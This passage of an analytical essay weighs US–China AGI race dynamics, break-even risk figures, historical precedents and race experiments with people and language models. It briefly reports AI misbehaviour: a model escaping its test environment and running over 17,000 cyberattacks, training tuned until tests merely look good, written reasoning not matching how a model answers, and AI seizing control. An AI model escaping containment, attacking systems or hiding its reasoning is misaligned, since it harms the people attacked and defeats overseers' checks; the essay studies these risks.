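In the running example, a lone win is worth having if the risk is 5 per cent but not if it is 20 per cent. Nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely. In 2024, Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness described the science of measuring alignment as still in its infancy. He imagined a laboratory that had caught its AI misbehaving, adjusted its training until the test results looked good, and then had to decide whether to continue without understanding what had changed.

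His proposed solution, using AI to do the alignment research, faces the same difficulty. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expresses the most optimism about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. Its author hopes that a lot of this work could make it safe to automate the rest. But a laboratory would still need a way to recognise wrong answers to questions that no person could check.

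Developers have also had trouble predicting which dangers will matter. Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary safety policies. When a company sets fixed requirements for future models, minor requirements can take up nearly all of its effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be covered. This is a sensible argument for flexible rules, but it also means that a developer could meet all its own requirements and still be wrong about its overall risk.

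The most direct way to find out what an AI is pursuing would be to examine its internal workings. Aschenbrenner doubted that researchers could ever fully reverse-engineer a superhuman system, but he expected more limited tools to be useful, such as lie detectors that look for the parts of a model that become active when it lies. He worried that many of these tools would fail on systems far smarter than people, because the tools mostly rely on a supervisor who already knows the right answers. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

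When nobody can measure the risk, the developer that goes ahead is likely to be the one that underestimates it most. Tan connects the saviour premium to this problem, which Nick Bostrom and his colleagues named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose the true risk is 15 per cent and each developer, judging independently, has a one in five chance of putting it below the break-even risk of 9.1 per cent. The chance that somebody wrongly decides to build AGI is then 20 per cent with one developer, 36 per cent with two and 67 per cent with five.

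Real developers read much of the same research, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead rises more slowly with their number than it would if their mistakes were independent. That chance is also limited because very few countries could build AGI. Even so, the only developer willing to proceed should treat the others' caution as evidence that it has underestimated the danger, unless they are holding back for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

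The curse and the saviour premium are different problems, although Tan treats the formula for the premium as a version of the curse. The premium depends on distrust of a particular rival, whereas the curse can arise even among people who want the same thing and trust each other completely, because they may still judge the danger differently. A government that is too confident in its own engineers and too suspicious of everyone else's would suffer from both.

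Amodei calls for binding outside tests, implying that a developer's own caution is not enough. But such rules could also help Anthropic by slowing less careful competitors. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble the material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, in which case governments might need stricter measures.

Without such rules, competition may push developers towards riskier methods. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner advised them to avoid long-term reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for as long as possible. He thought it was much more likely than training by imitation to give an AI dangerous goals. A year later, Brundage described reinforcement learning on harder and harder problems as part of the latest method for building models.

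## Do governments give the risk any weight?

The danger of AGI deters a government only if its leaders believe in it. Speeches are weak evidence of belief, because a government that ignored the risk would still want to sound responsible. Slowing down or giving up part of a lead is better evidence, because a government that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to do either. By that standard, there is little public evidence that either the United States or China gives misalignment much weight in deciding how fast to develop AGI.

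### Washington changes its tone

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race for the United States to win, and the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Rendall and colleagues note that the administration announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but showed little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also cite a report that staff cuts in early 2025 affected most federal employees working on AI, including people who worked on safety.

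In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of a new order on AI hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The order he signed in June asked companies to submit their most advanced models voluntarily, according to California Insider.

In July a new OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Trump responded that "we're looking at controls", but that he did not want the United States to come second to China, which he said had "virtually no controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). A week later the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Gioino (2026) reported that this too was voluntary, and PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that only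 a limited number of models would go through the reviews. Such tests may show how much damage a hacker could do with a model, but they reveal much less about what the model itself is trying to achieve.

By September the heads of several AI companies were asking for more government oversight. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on the United States "should justify recklessness". Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that the day before, he had accepted a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and blamed unnamed "negative forces"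 for the warnings.

Trump's tone then softened. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

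Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A national ban would commit the United States to holding back even if China did not. In the running example, at a risk of 15 per cent, that makes sense only if China is at least 48 per cent likely to hold back too.

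The US government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump later said that his administration had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, so the ban may have had more to do with that dispute than with fear of misalignment. Banning a finished model also does little to slow work on the next one.

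Chip exports are just as ambiguous. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But selling chips to a rival is hardly a sign of caution, because it speeds the rival up without slowing anyone down.

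### Is Beijing worried, and is it racing?

Chinese leaders sound more concerned. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". The official translation of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), also shows his high hopes for the technology. He urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", praised China's AI Plus Initiative and hoped that AI would gallop "with both speed and stability".

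His passage on control mentions abuse and malicious use, but not AI systems with goals of their own. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is more explicit. The long-term risks it lists include an AI that tries to seize control from people.

China has also begun to build institutions. It presented a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, whose author attended. In *Ahead of Beijing*, two former US officials, Kelly and Beall, describe quiet talks in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control. These steps may reflect real concern, but none of them requires a Chinese laboratory to slow down.

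Rendall and colleagues, writing in late 2026, agree with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier finding that China is not visibly racing for AGI. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. According to the Cairo Review article, China's leading developers are civilian companies that focus on civilian uses. The article suggests that officials in Beijing know of the American idea that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications.

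The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has used different evidence to argue against a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants, but the government could adopt the plan later. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes its intentions harder to judge, because a country that could not get enough chips would seem to be in no hurry even if it wanted to race.

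If Beijing is not racing to build AGI, it may be because it doubts AGI is close, not because it fears misalignment. A government with those doubts has no reason to hurry towards AGI or to fear it. Its restraint could end as soon as it changed its mind, whereas a government that feared losing control would have more reason to slow down as AGI approached.

### Talks, a hotline and two appeals

After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue with the United States. The US government issued no similar statement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports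 that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The two sides described the deal slightly differently. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it artificial intelligence in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

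Neither government slowed its AI development, but the channel could still be useful if each side used it to disclose accidents it would otherwise have hidden. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Reporting a loss of control over a system would mean admitting weakness to a main rival, so a government would be tempted to interpret its obligations narrowly.

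On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

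A country with no prospect of winning the race gives up little by supporting such appeals. It would suffer in a catastrophe but would not get the main benefits of winning, so it gains from other countries' restraint even if the risk is low. The two governments that would have to give up the most are missing from the Paris Call.

### Why officials might discount the risk

Because experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, an official can easily make the mistake of treating the risk as zero. Suppose one group of experts puts the risk at 15 per cent and another puts it at zero. With the payoffs of the running example, an official should turn down a lone win if the first group is more than 61 per cent likely to be right. If that group put the risk at 50 per cent, an 18 per cent chance that it was right would be enough.

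Policymakers also have no experience of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction. They criticise the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can constructively define something that people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They add that governments might stop worrying about later systems after aligning an early one.

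A leader's time in office also affects how much weight the risk gets. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each state as a single rational actor, whereas an American president faces elections every four years and may favour policies that bring quick benefits. Investment, growth and military contracts from AI arrive early, and so do the costs of caution. On the day Trump called the risks a hoax, share prices slipped at the prospect of a slower AI build-out, ABC News reported. If a leader in the running example gives a catastrophe only a quarter of its full weight because it seems far off, the break-even risk rises from 9.1 to 28.6 per cent. Xi faces no term limit and so should discount the distant future less, although he also has economic targets to meet.

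Governments get much of their advice from companies with money at stake. Rendall and colleagues report that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the race story. They compare this to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. In September 2025, President Trump told technology executives at a dinner that "we're making it very easy for you" to get electricity (Trump, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*, 2025). A year later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Trump on the phone that people were too alarmed about AI.

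But the companies do not all want the same thing. The Cairo Review article describes Anthropic as an influential supporter of chip controls against China, and Anthropic's chief executive now wants slower development and compulsory testing. Trump found this suspicious, and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would ruin them. That could equally be a reason to believe them, since they would be warning against their own products. But rules can also hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself, so a president who wants to ignore the warnings can find a selfish motive behind them.

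Fear of a rival probably influences governments most. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race for superintelligence. Governments already know the first two, which are that a rival overtakes the state and that the race leads to war. War could come from misjudgement, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles and both sides might expect to win. A state that was falling behind might also let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The third danger, that people lose control of the AI, has no precedent, so officials may find it less real than a rival they have watched for decades.

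The paper quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that thinking like that behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a prediction about how officials might reason, not a report of what any of them has said.

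Officials could accept a double-digit risk without being reckless by their own standards. For the running example, the table gives the highest risk at which a state would choose to win alone. In the last three rows, the state is certain that if it holds back, its rival will win with a safe AGI.

| How the state sees the choice | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| The rival will hold back; a catastrophe counts in full | 9.1% |
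| The rival will hold back; a catastrophe counts for a quarter | 28.6% |
| The rival will win, which is worth −4; a catastrophe counts in full | 12.7% |
| The rival will win, which is worth −4; a catastrophe counts for a quarter | 40% |
| The rival will win, which is worth −50; a catastrophe counts in full | 54.5% |

If the rival's system were as dangerous as its own, the state would accept any risk because, as Tan argues, it would face the same catastrophe either way. The risk it accepts therefore depends heavily on how likely officials think the rival is to build AGI. If the rival were only 50 per cent likely to build a safe AGI, and would otherwise hold back, the 54.5 per cent in the last row would fall to 31.8. Some American officials treat a Chinese race for AGI as certain, but the public evidence for it is thin.

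### Is perceived risk rising?

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a mutual pause becomes rational when leaders think a catastrophe would do enough harm, and they argue that this perceived harm is growing. They first cite the views of experts and the public. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In polling from 2025, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

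Governments seemed to give the risk some weight in 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The next month 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, and in 2024 several governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the perceived harm of losing control has become "a concrete driver of state policy".

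Public and expert alarm has grown since then. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OPB reported that the post had more than 70 million views within about a day. Heads of companies that once asked for freedom to build now ask governments to help them slow down. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) describes Europe and China as calling for guardrails while Trump dismissed the danger.

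The evidence that governments give the risk weight has weakened, at least for the United States. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025 and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. Biden's order required companies to share test results, while Trump's relies on them to share their models voluntarily. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but neither signed the Paris Call in 2026. Even the institutions of 2023 and 2024 mostly studied the risk and did not make either country slow down.

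The OpenAI incident in July 2026 partly tests Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not stop the race. It alarmed company heads, and governments agreed on an incident channel two months later. But within seven weeks, Trump went from talking about "looking at controls" to talking about a "hoax". An incident that harmed more people might have had a more lasting effect.

The argument also has a difficulty, because evidence of AI's danger is often also evidence of its power, and a more powerful technology is a bigger prize. Trump said after the OpenAI incident that whoever "wins with AI" would win, and that AI was bigger than the internet. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner's advantage is bigger, leaders must fear a catastrophe more before a mutual pause is stable. Perceived risk can therefore rise for years without making a pause more likely.

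Both governments would also have to keep seeing the risk as high. If each has an 80 per cent chance, each year, of continuing to take the risk seriously enough to keep a pact, and the two are independent, the pact has a 64 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 26 per cent chance of surviving three. A treaty that was hard to leave could survive a change of president or a drop in concern, but the two countries would have to sign it while both were worried.

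### If only one government takes the risk seriously

When holding back means giving up AGI, a worried government may have no good option. It races too if the danger is the same whether or not it joins, and drops out if joining would make the race much more dangerous. If a careful project can still win, the result depends on whether the worried government is ahead or behind.

Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, but their formulas can handle them. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A worried government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good, while an unworried one thinks it would be only as bad as a safe win is good.

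| Which government is worried | What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both race | 15% |
| Only the leader | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 5.7% |
| Only the laggard | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| Both | Both pause | 0% |

A worried leader pauses even when its rival races, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of finishing first. A worried laggard races if the leader does, because pausing alone would cut the risk only from 15 to 14.6 per cent and lose it most of its small chance of winning. If both are pausing, even an unworried leader has no reason to start racing. Doing so would raise its chance of winning from 88 to 97 per cent but add a 15 per cent chance that its victory ends in disaster.

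If Chinese leaders mean what they say, the present situation looks most like the case of a worried laggard. In July, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A country that far ahead has room to be careful if its rival is careful too, and even a government only mildly worried about AI could see this. But Trump has concluded that any serious restriction might end that lead, which would make more sense if the lead were small.

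A worried government could try to persuade the other, but each side has reasons to distrust the attempt. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Trump said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

A government that fears a rival's AI might also use force. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and that fear of a rival's uncontrolled AI would add another motive. They think complacency currently makes such a war less likely, since few governments would attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. That restraint would disappear if one government became convinced that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, so a sudden rise in perceived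 risk on one side could be dangerous.

A gentler option is for the worried state to share its safety research with its rival. In the running example, yielding to a rival whose project carries a 15 per cent risk is worth −18.4. If the shared research halved that risk, yielding would be worth −11.2. An unworried rival might well accept the research, as long as using it did not slow its project down.

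## What do past technologies and simulated races show?

Today's governments have not said what risk of losing control of AGI they would accept, but earlier governments made comparable decisions, with real stakes, about nuclear and biological weapons. Researchers have also had people play out AI races, which allow cleaner comparisons because the researchers can vary the stated risk and watch what the players do.

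### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a group of physicists in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the burning gas would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread. Teller later studied the problem in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. In a report dated 1946, they agreed with Bethe but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. According to Emery-Xu et al., Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first bomb test in July 1945.

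In 1959, Arthur Compton, who had supervised the early research, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe disputed this in 1976, saying that ignition had always been impossible, so there had never been such a probability to weigh.

A break-even risk of three in a million implies that a catastrophe is about 333,000 times as bad as success is good. The 5 and 10 per cent medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers are roughly 17,000 and 33,000 times Compton's limit. But Compton gave his figure 14 years after a test that had gone well, and it is easy to promise to stop at a level of danger that the calculations have already ruled out. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't prove that the wartime physicists were far more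 careful than today's AI companies.

Political leaders seem to have had little part in the decision. Robert Serber, who was at the Berkeley meeting, recalled that the question got into a document sent to Washington and that officials there kept asking about it. But there is no clear record of anyone asking Roosevelt or Truman whether to accept the risk.

Fear of Germany doesn't fully explain the decision either, because Germany surrendered nearly ten weeks before the test. By then the United States had spent about $2 billion on the project and was still fighting Japan. A race can build enough momentum to continue after the original rival drops out.

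As with AGI, a few experts were judging a danger to the whole world while under pressure to finish. But they could rely on a calculation, and nobody yet has one for misalignment. Even with good physics, scientists sometimes missed something. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the fuel's ingredients.

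### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill whole continents. A country that struck first might then face famine caused by its own weapons, even if its enemy never fired back. Tan's account of nuclear deterrence, by contrast, depends on retaliation.

Sagan wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he estimated at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. Each side had more than 20,000. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the science was uncertain and that the findings, if anything, strengthened the case for its existing policies, including new weapons and missile defence. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and publicised the danger, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986.

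Large cuts followed under the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. It may well have influenced him, but the failing Soviet economy or his better relationship with Washington could also have led him to seek cuts. It is hard to name a war plan that either side changed because of the research.

Officials found the warning about nuclear winter easy to discount because scientists disagreed about it, as experts do about misalignment. In 1986, two other climate researchers predicted much milder cooling. Still, nuclear winter was a weak test of whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone. Fear of retaliation already made a first strike look disastrous, so a second reason not to launch one could add little deterrence. The danger also came only from firing the weapons, not from building them.

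### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are more like AGI in this respect, because a pathogen can escape from the laboratory that makes it. It can also infect the side that uses it, which Emery-Xu and colleagues mention as one possible reason states have rarely used these weapons.

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". But his advisers also saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that American research would help poorer countries make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Restraint is easier when the prize is small. If a safe win in the running example were worth 0.5 instead of 10, the break-even risk would fall from 9.1 to 0.5 per cent.

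The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of employees. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project scientists, said the possibility of a rival catching up had encouraged them to favour performance over safety. The United States had stopped its own biological weapons programme, but that could not reassure people who had no way to check, or who assumed that any country in America's position would cheat.

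In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or more than 100 according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The government lied about the cause, blaming contaminated meat, which kept other countries from learning much from the leak. President Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992. The programme continued even though the leak was the kind of warning shot that some people hope will slow an AGI race.

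The American decision is the best precedent for a state giving up a dangerous weapon while its rival might not. But it is probably a weak guide to AGI, which could also bring enormous commercial benefits. The United States lost little by being wrong about the Soviet Union, because it still had its nuclear deterrent. A state that wrongly trusted a rival to give up AGI might have no comparable protection.

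### War games about AI

Role-playing games let people act out a race that hasn't happened yet. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. In a typical session, four teams representing governments and technology companies play with cards and dice for four to five hours.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Teams reached international agreements but often struggled to keep them. Good endings usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

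These are the facilitators' impressions of games that differed in many ways, so they cannot show how choices would change if the risk rose from 5 to 20 per cent. The designers also decided how dangerous hurried development would be, which partly determines how often a race ends badly. The players' behaviour is more informative, because they raced even though they had come to a game about the dangers of AI.

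RAND's exercises are closer to how a government makes decisions. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked a simulated National Security Council committee to recommend a US response to a fictional AI emergency. They ran the scenario four times.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that participants in a related exercise wanted a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which might include reviews where someone could question the system's safety. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. But believing in a first-mover advantage may not have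 made participants more aggressive, since people who favour bold action may also be quicker to believe that such an advantage would be decisive.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

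A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The loser kept whatever they had earned in the rounds.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 players from each model, 420 in all, with the 340 people. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for the people and for the five models that have a full breakdown by risk, with 20 players per model at each risk level. It also shows the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

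| Who chose | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

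The people hardly responded to the stated risk. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely at a 90 per cent risk than at 60, but they found no difference. A 10 per cent group, added later, did make more unsafe choices, but 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group facing a 60 per cent risk. In an analysis that allowed for nationality and other differences, the effect of the stated risk was no longer statistically significant.

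This is surprising because the level of risk changes the players' incentives considerably. Suppose each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two unsafe players can expect 61.2 points each and two safe players 59, so the game is a deadlock, and neither player has reason to be safe. At 60 and 90 per cent it is an assurance game, in which each player does best by being safe if the other is. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a player should be safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the other will be. When it is 90 per cent, they need to be only 3 per cent sure.

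Real players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which made an occasional unsafe choice attractive even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race at 90 per cent risk, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins outright, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That raises their expected payoff from 59 points to 99.4. But people made unsafe choices much more often than that. A winner who chose unsafe development 56.4 per cent of the time would have had a 51 per cent chance of losing everything.

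The rival's previous choice mattered much more. If the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, a player's odds of doing the same more than doubled. Each player's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, predicted almost nothing about how they played.

The evidence for the claim in the experiment's title is weaker. After a round in which both sides chose safe development, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. But after players had chosen unsafe development themselves, those who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers did not plan these analyses of the race's history in advance, and they warn against treating the results as proof of cause and effect.

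### Language models are poor stand-ins for people

GPT-5.4 nano made unsafe choices 54 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, almost the same as the 56 per cent for people, but its choices depended much less than theirs on what the opponent had just done. The other models averaged between 17 per cent, for GPT-5 nano, and 83 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent, but it nearly always chose unsafe development when the stated risk was low and almost never when it was high. No single model reproduced the variety of human play.

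Small changes to the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the risk itself does. Pham and colleagues tried six descriptions of a company's executive, from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A ministry that used such models to predict how Beijing or Washington would behave might therefore get back the assumptions it had written into the prompt.

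A low rate of unsafe choices doesn't mean a model understands the danger, either. When Pham and colleagues audited a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They did not audit the seven main models this way.

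They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 per cent of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4 nano's rate stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures are a poor test of whether more states would make a race more dangerous.

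### From players to governments

In both experiments, a reckless winner could ruin only itself. Selfish players are deterred more by a loss they bear alone than by one they share. Real people might be more careful if their choices could harm others, but neither experiment tested this.

The players were also individuals acting as companies, with two minutes for each decision and a few pounds to lose. A government has longer to think and many more people who can object. It also has intelligence agencies, elections and laboratories with their own interests. People who treat a 90 per cent chance of losing £2 much like a 60 per cent chance might take more care over a risk to their country. But officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, whereas the experiment showed it on screen in every round.

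War games can include some of these complications, but they usually have too few runs to separate a pattern from chance. War on the Rocks reports that small samples and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, even in games presented as analytic. A simulated committee that chose to race only 47 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of racing in all four runs of an exercise, if the runs were independent.

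The historical decisions, by contrast, were real, but there are very few of them, and the prize, the rival and the science differed each time. The record also has a survivorship bias that no historian can correct, because if a government had gambled with human survival and lost, nobody would be here to write about it.

In both the cases and the experiment, people paid close attention to what they thought a rival was doing. The Soviet biologists worried about an American programme that no longer existed, and the players in the experiment followed each other into unsafe development. This makes it more plausible that a visible pause would influence a rival, and that a hidden one would not. It doesn't show whether a president would give up AGI at a risk of 10 per cent.

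A better test would put officials in an exercise where a disaster would destroy both sides, and vary only the stated risk between runs. The organisers would need nearly 100 runs at each level of risk to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of teams that raced.
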